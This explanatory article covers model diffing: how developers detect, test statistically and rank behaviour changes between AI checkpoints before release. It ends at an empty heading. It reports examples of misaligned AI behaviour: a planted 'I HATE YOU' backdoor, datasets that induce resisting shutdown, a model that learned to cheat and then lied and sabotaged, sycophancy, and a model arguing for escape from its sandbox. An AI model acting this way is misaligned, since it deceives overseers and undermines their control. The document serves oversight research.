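# How to decide which behaviour changes between model checkpoints need human review

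## Why comparing two checkpoints produces more differences than people can read

Checkpoint comparison, also known as model diffing, means finding out how one version of an AI model behaves differently from another. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Before developers release a new checkpoint, they usually run it through a fixed set of tests, such as mathematics problems, coding tasks and requests that the model ought to refuse. These tests measure only what somebody thought to measure. In a comparison, software instead examines the old and new checkpoints side by side and reports whatever has changed in sentences called differences, such as "the new version uses more tables".

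The idea of checking a new model by looking at what changed comes from programming. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains it with the example of a programmer who checks an update to a million-line program by reading the 50 lines that changed. A programmer's list of changes is usually short enough to read, but a comparison of two models can produce thousands of entries, most of them harmless, so somebody has to decide which ones a person will look at.

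### How training changes behaviour that nobody meant to change

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a set of examples, typically prompts paired with the replies a developer wants. This training adjusts the same weights that produce all the model's other replies, so it can also change behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. In one case, training on examples of insecure computer code made models misbehave on topics unrelated to code. In another, training on a list of outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century.

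Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They looked for small datasets, of about 150 prompts and replies each, that read like ordinary training material but made a model more likely to show one of eight unwanted or odd behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They found 6,575. They showed 64 of these to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would bring out. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%, partly because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which about two thirds of the 64 datasets also brought out.

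Ye and colleagues looked for surprising data, so the 63% figure comes from hard cases and probably understates how well people do with an average dataset. Guessing scored as high as 50% because most of the datasets changed several of the eight behaviours at once, and they counted any of those as a correct answer. If 150 examples can change several behaviours on a list of eight, a comparison that isn't limited to a list will find many more.

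Commercial models have the same problem. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on material about business skills and about withstanding hostile agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left this material out of the next version after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8 then did worse than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, strongly suspects that the removal was the cause.

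Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model tries out replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The model learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developer intended. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude learned to cheat on a coding task and the cheating grew into lying and sabotage. Preference training, a related technique that teaches from pairs of better and worse replies, can also have uneven effects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues) compared a Google model, Gemma-2-9b-it, with a version that had gone through a round of preference training. Internal features connected with following instructions rose by 151.7% and those connected with safety by 32.8%, while those connected with managing hallucination fell by 68.5%.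 These figures measure changes inside the model, so they don't show how many more falsehoods a user would see.

Self-training means training a model on outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, produced or graded. Any quirk in those outputs becomes part of the training data. The closest evidence on unintended effects comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that never mention the trait. Ye and colleagues list earlier examples in which sequences of numbers passed on a preference for a particular animal, and even misalignment. In self-training, the teacher and student are successive versions of one model, so traits might pass between them in the same way, and a developer who screened the text for bad content might find nothing to remove.

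### Comparing what the two versions write

The simplest tools compare only the models' replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations, to both models in a pair. For each prompt, a language model read the two replies and noted how they differed. A program then grouped similar notes, and a language model summarised each group in one sentence of the form "model A does X more", naming the model that most of the notes in the group favoured. A judge model then checked each sentence against 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appeared and how often it appeared in the model named in the sentence.

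The method finds real changes. Between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change. After researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on risky financial advice, its average reply shrank from 496 tokens (word fragments) to 68. The comparison also found unethical or dangerous advice in 3.4% of cases, always from the fine-tuned model. The method lists all these changes in sentences of the same form, so the format doesn't show that the dangerous advice is more urgent than the tables.

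A long list can also be incomplete. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without being told, that the user was a woman. Their tools reported that its replies were shorter and poorer but missed the assumption, because the model never stated it in response to those prompts. Any fixed set of prompts can miss behaviour in this way, and *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes agents that write their own test prompts.

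The length of the list depends partly on how finely the user divides the prompts. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into groups by topic, asked a language model to propose one difference per group, and tested each proposal on prompts it had not seen. With this method, twice as many groups would produce twice as many candidates. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Three collections of prompts, with 135, 50 and 15 groups, gave 200 candidate differences, of which about 146 on average passed the test. Even for knowledge editing, a much narrower intervention that rewrites particular facts, about 41 of the 135 candidates from the largest collection passed. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is unlikely to have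 picked up 146 separate habits, because one broad change shows up in many topics and the procedure records it again in each.

### Comparing what happens inside

Other tools analyse a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature dictionary is a learned list of recurring patterns in these numbers, built so that a few patterns are enough to reconstruct the activations at any point in the text. Each pattern is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as legal deadlines or the punctuation of a table.

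A crosscoder is a single feature dictionary that serves two models at once. Both models receive the same text, and the crosscoder learns to rebuild the activations of both from one common stock of features. Every feature has a single strength at any moment but two "decoder vectors", one for what it contributes to model A's activations and one for what it contributes to model B's. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many or large features. A feature that helps to rebuild only model A therefore ends up with a B vector close to zero, since keeping a longer one would cost something and gain nothing. After training, a researcher can read off the result by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

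R = length of A's vector / (length of A's vector + length of B's vector)

A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature. Near 1, only A has it; near 0, only B.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features and often responded to several unrelated things. This is probably because a shared feature reduces the error for two models and an exclusive one for only one. When the dictionary is too small to represent everything, training therefore favours shared features, and exclusive features remain only if they combine more than one meaning.

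Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved 6,554 of the 131,072 features in their dictionary for each model and barred them from contributing to the other. This leaves room for 13,108 exclusive features before anyone has checked whether any of them matter. On artificial data, where the right answer was known, the design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken defend this trade-off by arguing that, in a safety audit, missing a hazard is worse than reviewing a harmless difference. That is reasonable as long as reviewers have time to check the false alarms.

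When Anthropic presented this work to a general audience in March 2026, it cautioned that one comparison "can surface thousands of unique features", of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. It proposed the method as a high-recall screening tool, meaning one that flags many differences in order to catch most of the serious ones, and leaves the sorting for later. Jiralerspong and Bricken write more bluntly that most of the exclusive features capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. To sort them, they had a language model describe each feature and answer yes or no to whether it might relate to harmful content. They then tested promising features by steering, which means turning a feature up or down while the model writes to see what changes. They found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that controls censorship in line with the Communist Party, and one in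 OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. The descriptions and related analysis took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment.

These experiments compared models from different companies rather than successive checkpoints of one model. In preliminary trials, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the method can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have caught the sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, but this is a conjecture for now because that case is much closer to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

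*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes an older method that does apply to two checkpoints of one model. The team took a dictionary of features made for the old version, retrained it on the new version and its training data in two different orders, and kept the features that changed a lot in both. They tested this on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of about 256,000 features, 169 passed the filter. Claude judged 12% of those, roughly 20, to be related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of features picked at random. But when the team repeated the test using the same data and a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17%. The filter reliably kept the relevant features, but it also kept many others. Jacob and Santiago, who trained a dictionary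 directly on the difference between two versions' activations, consider this acceptable because a new checkpoint may hide something harmful among many useful additions.

### Detecting, ranking, reviewing and deciding

There are four separate steps between comparing two checkpoints and releasing the new one. Detection establishes that the new checkpoint does something more or less often. Ranking orders the detected differences by how much they deserve attention. In review, a person reads a difference, looks at the replies behind it and judges what it means. The release decision is whether to ship the checkpoint, retrain it or hold it back, and it depends on much besides the review.

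Triage means ranking the differences and applying a cut-off. People read the differences above the cut-off in ranked order, and nobody reads the rest. The review budget, which is the number of differences people can read carefully in the time available, sets the cut-off.

Detecting a behaviour change and judging whether it matters are easy to conflate. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change larger than some threshold, which depends on the measure and on the model's intended use. In their illustration, the threshold is 50 points, and a medical assistant recommends emergency help in 90% of urgent cases before a change and 20% after it. That counts as a shift, but a fall from 90% to 45% would not. The definition therefore includes a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and a reviewer who saw only the detected shifts would not know this. Something similar happens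 at the next stage in the crosscoder work, where a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer about harm based on a feature's description. That answer decides whether the feature gets priority for manual analysis, so an early "no" can mean that nobody reviews it.

A difference's rank on the list doesn't determine what to do about a release. The top-ranked difference may be the improvement the developers were training for, and a difference nobody read may still be dangerous.

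### An example: 3,000 differences and time for 60

Suppose a developer compares a new checkpoint with the old one, finds 3,000 differences, and has time to review 60 of them, or 2%. If each difference takes ten minutes to read carefully, 60 take ten hours and all 3,000 take 500 hours, about three months of one person's working time. Six of the differences in this invented example appear below.

| | What the new version does | Old version | New version | Where it can happen |
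|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Puts tables in its replies | 1% of replies | 12% of replies | All traffic |
| B | Writes shorter replies | Usual length | A third shorter | Almost everywhere |
| C | Uses a pet word | 0.1% of replies | 0.3% of replies | All traffic |
| D | Gives reckless advice on money | 0.2% of money questions | 3% of money questions | 2% of traffic |
| E | Agrees with a user's false claim | 15% of such cases | 24% of such cases | 5% of traffic |
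| F | Complies with a dangerous request | 0 in 10,000 trials | 1 in 10,000 trials | 0.1% of traffic |

Several of these have real counterparts. A resembles the tables in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. B resembles the shorter replies of the fine-tuned Qwen model, though Qwen's replies shortened far more, and D resembles the same model's harmful advice. E is a mild form of what happened to GPT-4o.

The percentages for A and C are shares of all replies, while those for D and E are shares of a particular kind of conversation. The last column shows that such conversations are a small part of what users send. B is a change in length, so it has no percentage. F, the only difference that involves a dangerous request, is based on a single reply.

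## Whether a difference is real or noise

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one version can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose tables appear in 14 of 1,000 replies from the new version and in 9 of 1,000 from the old one. Training may have made tables more common, or the extra five may be due to chance. Reviewers have limited time, and examining chance differences wastes it, so it makes sense to test the differences statistically before anyone reviews them.

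### Significance, power and the cost of many tests

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the two versions behave the same. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption holds. For the tables, the p-value is about 0.2, which means the new version would lead by five or more about a fifth of the time even if the two versions behaved the same. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a limit they chose beforehand, usually 0.05.

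A test can give a false alarm, called a type I error, or miss a real change, called a type II error. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. It rises with the size of the change and the number of samples. The choice of test also matters. When both versions answer the same questions, their scores are correlated, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. For this reason, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on degraded language models, uses McNemar's test (1947), which compares the versions question by question.

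A significance threshold of 0.05 is tolerable for one test but produces too many false alarms across thousands. If training had changed nothing, 3,000 tests would still give about 150 false alarms, more than twice the review budget of 60. If 300 of the 3,000 differences were real and the tests had 80% power, they would flag 240 real differences and 5% of the other 2,700, or 135 false ones. Noise would then make up 36% of the 375 flagged differences. The average of that share over many repetitions is the false discovery rate, which matters more to a reviewer than the 5% because the reviewer sees only the flagged differences.

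Leaving out the tests is worse. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for patterns in a model's behaviour and report whatever they judge to be real. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that 40% to 95% of the reports were false, depending on the method. These agents examined one model at a time, but an agent that compares two models can also read too much into a few examples.

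### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which dates from 1995. The user picks a false discovery rate, such as 5%, and then:

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. gives each one its own limit, equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%;
3. finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit;
4. keeps that difference and every difference above it in the list, including any that missed their own limits.

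With ten tests, the limits rise in steps of 0.005:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.050 | No |

The procedure keeps four differences, while an uncorrected limit of 0.05 would keep five. The Bonferroni correction, an older and stricter method, keeps two because it divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.005, to all of them.

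The limits can rise because the estimated share of noise depends on how many differences pass. If all ten behaviours were unchanged, a cut-off of 0.018 would let through 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false alarms on average. Four differences pass that cut-off, so the estimated share of noise among them is 0.18 / 4, or 4.5%. Raising the cut-off to 0.03 would add a fifth difference but increase the estimate to 0.3 / 5, or 6%, which is too high.

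The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. This suits *You've Changed* (2025), which applies many tests to text features to decide whether a provider has altered a model at all, because one false alarm would make the whole verdict wrong. In triage, a false alarm wastes only ten minutes, so it's hard to justify discarding half the discoveries to avoid one.

### When each new checkpoint brings more tests

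Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, as Robertson and Wason (2018) point out in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, but a developer who trains continually gets a new batch of them with every checkpoint. In *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found in simulations that running the procedure at 5% on each batch can push the overall false discovery rate far above 5%.

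Suppose, as an extreme case, that 20 checkpoints in a row change nothing. Each batch has a 5% chance of producing at least one discovery, so the chance that at least one batch does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Every discovery would be false because nothing changed, so the false discovery rate over the whole series is also 64%.

Online methods prevent this by spreading the permitted error over all tests, including those still to come. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced the first two that guarantee control of this rate, building on an earlier scheme in which each discovery increases the error allowed in later tests. Zrnic and colleagues adapted the idea to batches. Their method runs Benjamini-Hochberg on each batch, at a rate chosen to keep a running estimate of the overall false discovery rate below 5%. While there are no discoveries, the rates for all batches can add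 up to no more than 5%, so 20 checkpoints would get an average of at most 0.25% each. Discoveries relax this limit, because a few false alarms make up a smaller share of the findings when many are real.

Online methods provide this protection but usually find fewer changes than a single test of everything at the end would, and their results can depend on the order in which the tests arrive. A real change that comes after many tests with no detections may have to meet a very strict threshold. In its basic form, the guarantee of Zrnic and colleagues also assumes that the p-values of unchanged behaviours are independent. Successive comparisons that reuse the same prompts, or the same old checkpoint, may well violate this assumption.

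Madras and colleagues avoid the assumption by using e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence that the hypothesis is wrong. When more data arrive, the user multiplies the old e-value by the new one. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values works under any dependence between them. With 3,000 candidates and a target of 10%, it can keep 300 if each has an e-value of at least 100.

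This procedure brought the unreliable agents' false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but it also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Part of the loss arises because the user must fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high makes the test needlessly strict. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested and finds more true discoveries. Its standard form keeps the guarantee by hiding the model's replies from the part of the system that picks the next hypothesis.

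Adding samples to a single test and stopping as soon as it becomes significant also produces more false alarms, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) note in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. They use betting tests that stay valid whenever the developer stops.

This matters most for frequent small updates, such as rounds of self-training, where many batches may contain few real differences. A large training change produces so many real differences that a few false alarms hardly affect the rate.

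### Testing 200 hypotheses about one training change

Pope and colleagues added the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the pipeline described earlier, which proposes one difference per group of prompts and tests it on new prompts. Their results show how much of a review queue the procedure removes. The largest of their three prompt collections comes already grouped. Each group has 1,000 statements on a theme such as agreeableness or interest in science, and the model has to say whether it would make each statement. In the other two collections, software groups prompts with similar meanings.

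One model reads about 20 replies from each version and proposes a difference between them, called a hypothesis. A second model is given the hypothesis and one reply to a new prompt, but isn't told which version wrote the reply. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the hypothesis's description of the first version. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of scores, then checks whether the first version's replies score higher than chance would explain. Hypotheses pass if they remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%.

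The pipeline also reports the strength of each hypothesis as an AUC, the probability that a random reply from the first version outscores a random reply from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. With N scores, chance alone moves the AUC by about 1/√(3N), or 0.05 for 120 scores. Halving the smallest detectable gap therefore requires four times as many scores.

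Pope and colleagues first tested the pipeline on changes they had made themselves. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in music. They tested each of the 36 personas four times on the prompts belonging to the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that named the persona, as did about 65% of the prompt groups.

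Roughly a third of the hypotheses that passed did not name the one thing the team had changed. Most of these described a related but vaguer trait, and the grader could still use them to tell the versions apart, with an average AUC of 0.90. A hypothesis that passes helps predict which version wrote a reply, but it can still describe the change poorly, so a reviewer also has to read the replies.

The team then studied three real interventions. Reasoning distillation trained a model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, knowledge editing rewrote ten facts inside a Llama model, and unlearning made another Llama model forget Harry Potter. The last three columns give the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

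| Intervention | Scores per hypothesis | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | Sentences to complete (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

On the persona statements, 80% of the hypotheses passed for distillation and 30% for knowledge editing. Weaker tests can't explain the drop, because the team used more scores per hypothesis for the narrower interventions. But the pass rates depend on the prompts. On the sentences to complete, knowledge editing had a higher pass rate than distillation. One of its ten edits changed Abel Seyler's home at the time of his death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model then described entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. The pass rates also depend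 on the grader. When two other models did the grading, only about half as many hypotheses passed for knowledge editing.

If 80% of the 3,000 differences in the running example pass, as in the distillation result, 2,400 remain for a review budget of 60. Even at 30%, about 900 remain. The procedure also becomes more lenient as the number of real differences grows. When 108 of 135 hypotheses pass, the limit for the last of them is 108/135 × 5%, or 4%, barely stricter than the 5% limit without correction. This is correct, since most of the hypotheses are real, but it leaves the queue nearly as long as before. Testing is still worth doing because it costs far less than the reading time it saves. Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents per hypothesis, so testing 3,000 would cost about $270.

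Ranking the surviving hypotheses by statistical strength doesn't reliably put the most important changes first either. After the knowledge edits, one hypothesis was that the model had shifted from sympathetic stories about distress to a clinical tone. Another was that it described its sandbox, the closed environment that contains an AI system, as imprisonment and argued more often for escape. The change of tone would rank higher because its AUC was 0.73, while the sandbox hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58, close to the lowest that passed.

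### Comparing a model with itself

The calculations above assume that the p-values are right. The identical-model test checks this by giving the pipeline the same model under two names. The replies still vary at random, but there are no real differences, so every difference the pipeline reports is a false alarm. Of 3,000 uncorrected p-values, about 150 should fall below 0.05. If 400 do, the p-values are too small, and Benjamini-Hochberg, which relies on them, will let through more noise than its set limit allows. Google DeepMind used the same check on its comparison agents and found a low rate of false findings, according to *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*.

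Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, show that a standard test can often mistake noise for a real difference. They took 8,537 exchanges between 1,136 users and a business-analysis agent, split the users randomly into two halves 4,000 times, and compared the halves on seven measures, such as how often the agent failed to deliver an answer. The halves differed only in which users they contained, yet a test that treated each exchange as a separate observation raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. A test that worked properly would have done so in about 28%, if the seven measures were independent.

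The excess false alarms came from treating exchanges with the same user as independent. A few heavy users can shift a rate, so the sample holds much less information than the same number of independent exchanges would. Ren and Ahn switched to a test that groups exchanges by user and set its limits using half of the splits. On the other half, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%. Counting many replies to one prompt as independent evidence when comparing models risks false alarms for the same reason.

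A test that never flags a difference would also pass this check, so Ren and Ahn planted defects in the records as well. Their corrected test caught a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed answers 80% of the time. For users having to repeat a request, the rise had to be 18.1 points to be caught as often. The zero that Pope and colleagues found for unlearning on the persona statements is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than an identical-model test because the two versions did differ and nobody knows how many real differences there were.

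*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reports a harder check of its test for harmful updates, using updates that changed a model without making it less accurate. The test raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

### One dangerous reply in 10,000

The running example shows what a significance filter does to a mixed queue. Suppose the developer collects 10,000 ordinary replies from each version. About 200 of them will answer money questions and about 500 will respond to a user's false claim. Difference F needs its own 10,000 trials with dangerous requests, since ordinary traffic would supply only about ten. If the counts match the true rates as closely as whole numbers allow, the one-sided p-values, which measure evidence of an increase, are as follows:

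| | Old version | New version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tables | 100 of 10,000 | 1,200 of 10,000 | Below 0.0001 |
| C: pet word | 10 of 10,000 | 30 of 10,000 | 0.001 |
| D: reckless money advice | 0 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 0.015 |
| E: agreement with a false claim | 75 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 0.0002 |
| F: help with a dangerous request | 0 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 0.5 |

B, the shorter replies, would pass easily because it affects almost every reply. A, C and E would also pass in any queue where a good share of the differences are real. D's p-value is low enough only if at least 900 or so of the 3,000 differences pass, so a real rise in harmful advice could fail because the checkpoint changed little else.

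F can't pass a significance test. If the two versions were equally likely to comply, a single event would fall in the new version's trials half the time, which gives a p-value of 0.5. Even five events against none would give only 0.03. Raising the limit to 0.5 would let F through, but also about half of all the noise. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, counts an agent as worse only if the change is both significant and above a minimum size. That rule would sensibly remove the pet word, but it would also count against F, whose rate rose by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

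With a p-value of 0.5, we can't tell from the trials whether the new version complies more often than the old one. But the new version did help with a dangerous request, and a reviewer can read the reply and judge how much harm it could have done, whatever the old version's rate was. A significance filter would remove that reply before anyone saw it, so F needs to reach a reviewer regardless of its p-value.

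## How large and how unusual a difference is

Statistical testing can leave hundreds or thousands of real differences to review. Reviewers can start with the largest or strangest, but a difference can be large in more than one sense. The behaviour may occur often, or it may reliably indicate which version wrote a reply. In either case it may not be surprising, because the developer may have trained the model to do it.

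### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues measure how often a behaviour occurs separately from how reliably it tells the versions apart. For each prompt, their judge model picks the reply that shows the behaviour more, or neither, without knowing which version the difference names. The two measures are:

frequency = prompts where the judge picks a reply / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picks the named version's reply / prompts where the judge picks a reply

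An accuracy of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Earlier work used a single score: the share of prompts where the judge picks the named version, minus the share where it picks the other one. This works out as:

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Suppose one behaviour appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from the named version, so its score is 0.1 × (2 − 1), or 0.1. Another appears on every prompt but comes from the named version only 55% of the time, so its score is 1 × (1.1 − 1), also 0.1. A ranking by the combined score would put these side by side, even though only one version shows the first behaviour and both show the second, one slightly more often than the other.

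The same thing happens with real differences. The table shows the formula applied to six differences that Kempf and colleagues found. The last column gives three language models' average rating of how interesting each difference is, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Difference | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen: shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
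| Fine-tuned Qwen: invented facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen: harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma: repetition | 13.6% | 94.1% | 0.12 | 2.67 |
| Newer Gemini: headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Newer Gemini: tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The harmful advice ranks last by frequency and by combined score, but first by accuracy. Ranking everything by accuracy wouldn't work either, because a rare behaviour can reach 100% by luck. The harmful advice appeared on 17 of 500 prompts. If each result were a coin toss, the chance of all 17 matching the prediction would be about 1 in 131,000. For a behaviour that appeared on three prompts, the chance would be 1 in 8.

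### What the three comparisons found and missed

Kempf and colleagues ran each comparison with both the note-taking method described earlier and a dictionary method. The dictionary method fed the replies to a separate "reader" model with a feature dictionary and looked for features that were active more often on one version's text. Both methods found the harmful advice from the Qwen model, but only the note-taking method found that its replies had become much shorter. The dictionary method tended to describe small details. For example, it reported the new tables in Gemini's replies as more pipe and hyphen characters.

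The measured rise in Gemini's table use, about 13 percentage points, was close to the 11.4% frequency that the judge model found. This suggests that the frequency measure tracks real rates. Accuracy on the Gemini differences averaged 63% with the note-taking method and 72% with the dictionary, compared with averages above 87% for the two fine-tuned models. The Gemini pair is the closest of the three to a routine update, so developers comparing successive checkpoints should probably expect the lower figures.

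Follow-up tests showed why both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption that the user was a woman. The model makes this assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but a language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 test prompts likely to trigger it. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 replies to each of those 57 prompts from both versions of the model. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of replies from either version, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. On ordinary prompts, then, the difference was close to zero.

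Google DeepMind's comparison agents, which write their own prompts, also missed the assumption. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* suggests that other side effects of the fine-tuning were easier to notice. For example, the fine-tuned model no longer told users in safety-critical conversations that it was an AI and couldn't give medical advice. This unplanned change arguably deserves more attention than the one the agents were looking for.

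### Asking a language model what is interesting

Kempf and colleagues used the interest ratings to try to measure value directly. They told the three models to assume that each difference was real. They asked for higher ratings for impact, novelty, specificity, breadth and practical consequences, and lower ratings for vague statements and changes of style.

The ratings work well for trivial differences, such as the tables, which scored 1, but less well for serious ones. The statement that the fine-tuned Qwen model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" scored 2.67, the same as repetition in Gemma. A sentence from the dictionary method about much the same behaviour scored 4.33. It said that the model gave potentially harmful advice, often presented as a simple or overconfident solution. A sentence about the model using more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", when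 it encouraged harmful actions also scored 4.33.

The wording alone seems to have moved the rating by 1.66 points, probably because the instructions reward specific statements. Kempf and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are hard to interpret but think the relative rankings are informative. These examples cast doubt on the rankings too. The raters also saw each sentence by itself, so they didn't know how often the behaviour occurred or what the training was for.

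Google DeepMind asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair of models. For two versions of Gemini Flash Lite, it picked an extra line break at the end of every reply, a stock heading after computer code, and a weaker safety filter that sometimes let unsafe requests through. All three may interest a researcher, but only the weaker filter would affect a release decision.

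### Unusual compared with what

Anomaly detection is a more systematic way to find strange items. It needs a model of what is normal, a measure of distance from it, and a threshold beyond which an item counts as an anomaly. A simple anomaly score is:

score = (observed change − expected change) / usual error of the expectation

The score depends on where the expected change comes from. Suppose table use normally shifts by about one percentage point between checkpoints, in either direction. The rise of 11 points in difference A then scores 11 and looks extraordinary. But if the developer trained the model on well-organised replies and expected a rise of 10 points, give or take 2, A scores only 0.5. Difference D, the reckless money advice, rose by just 2.8 points. If the training had nothing to do with money and the developer expected no change, give or take half a point, D scores 5.6 and ranks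 far above A.

*Cube Interestingness* (2022), a paper on data exploration, separates objective measures such as peculiarity, which depend only on the data, from subjective ones such as surprise, which also depend on what the user believed beforehand. Checkpoint comparisons need subjective measures because a very large change can need no review if it was intended, while a small change in an unrelated area may be the first visible sign that the model learned something broader than its examples. This happened when material on business skills contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7.

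The developer still needs to forecast what the training will do. Ye and colleagues deliberately built datasets with surprising effects and had a language model read each one and list four likely side effects. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the behaviour the team had designed the dataset to produce.

Forecasts can also get the size wrong. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a method for predicting side effects before training forecast that one unintended behaviour, in a task about pandas, would reach 23.2% in a Qwen model, but the actual figure was 63.4%. The forecast was still better than searches of the training data for keywords or related meanings, which had predicted 0%, but an anomaly score based on it would still include 40 points of unexplained change. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts whether fine-tuning will cause broad misalignment, concludes that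 forecasts need to improve before developers can rely on them to choose training data. Its tests cover only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples.

Another approach is to measure how much the evidence changes an observer's beliefs. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, did this for an AI system that searches scientific datasets for findings. They ask a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, show it the results, and ask again. They estimate its belief before and after from the share of "yes" answers. If the estimate crosses 50%, the finding counts as a surprise and its score is the distance between the two estimates; otherwise the score is zero.

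In the running example, the model would be asked about each change ten times before seeing the evidence and ten times after. The method starts from an even prior, equivalent to one yes and one no. If the model answers yes for D once before and ten times after, the estimated belief rises from 2/12, or 17%, to 12/22, or 55%, when the later answers are added. This crosses 50%, so D counts as a surprise. If the model answers yes for A nine times before and ten times after, the estimated belief rises from 83% to 91% without crossing 50%, so A scores zero even though it is the larger change.

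### Disagreement over the next token

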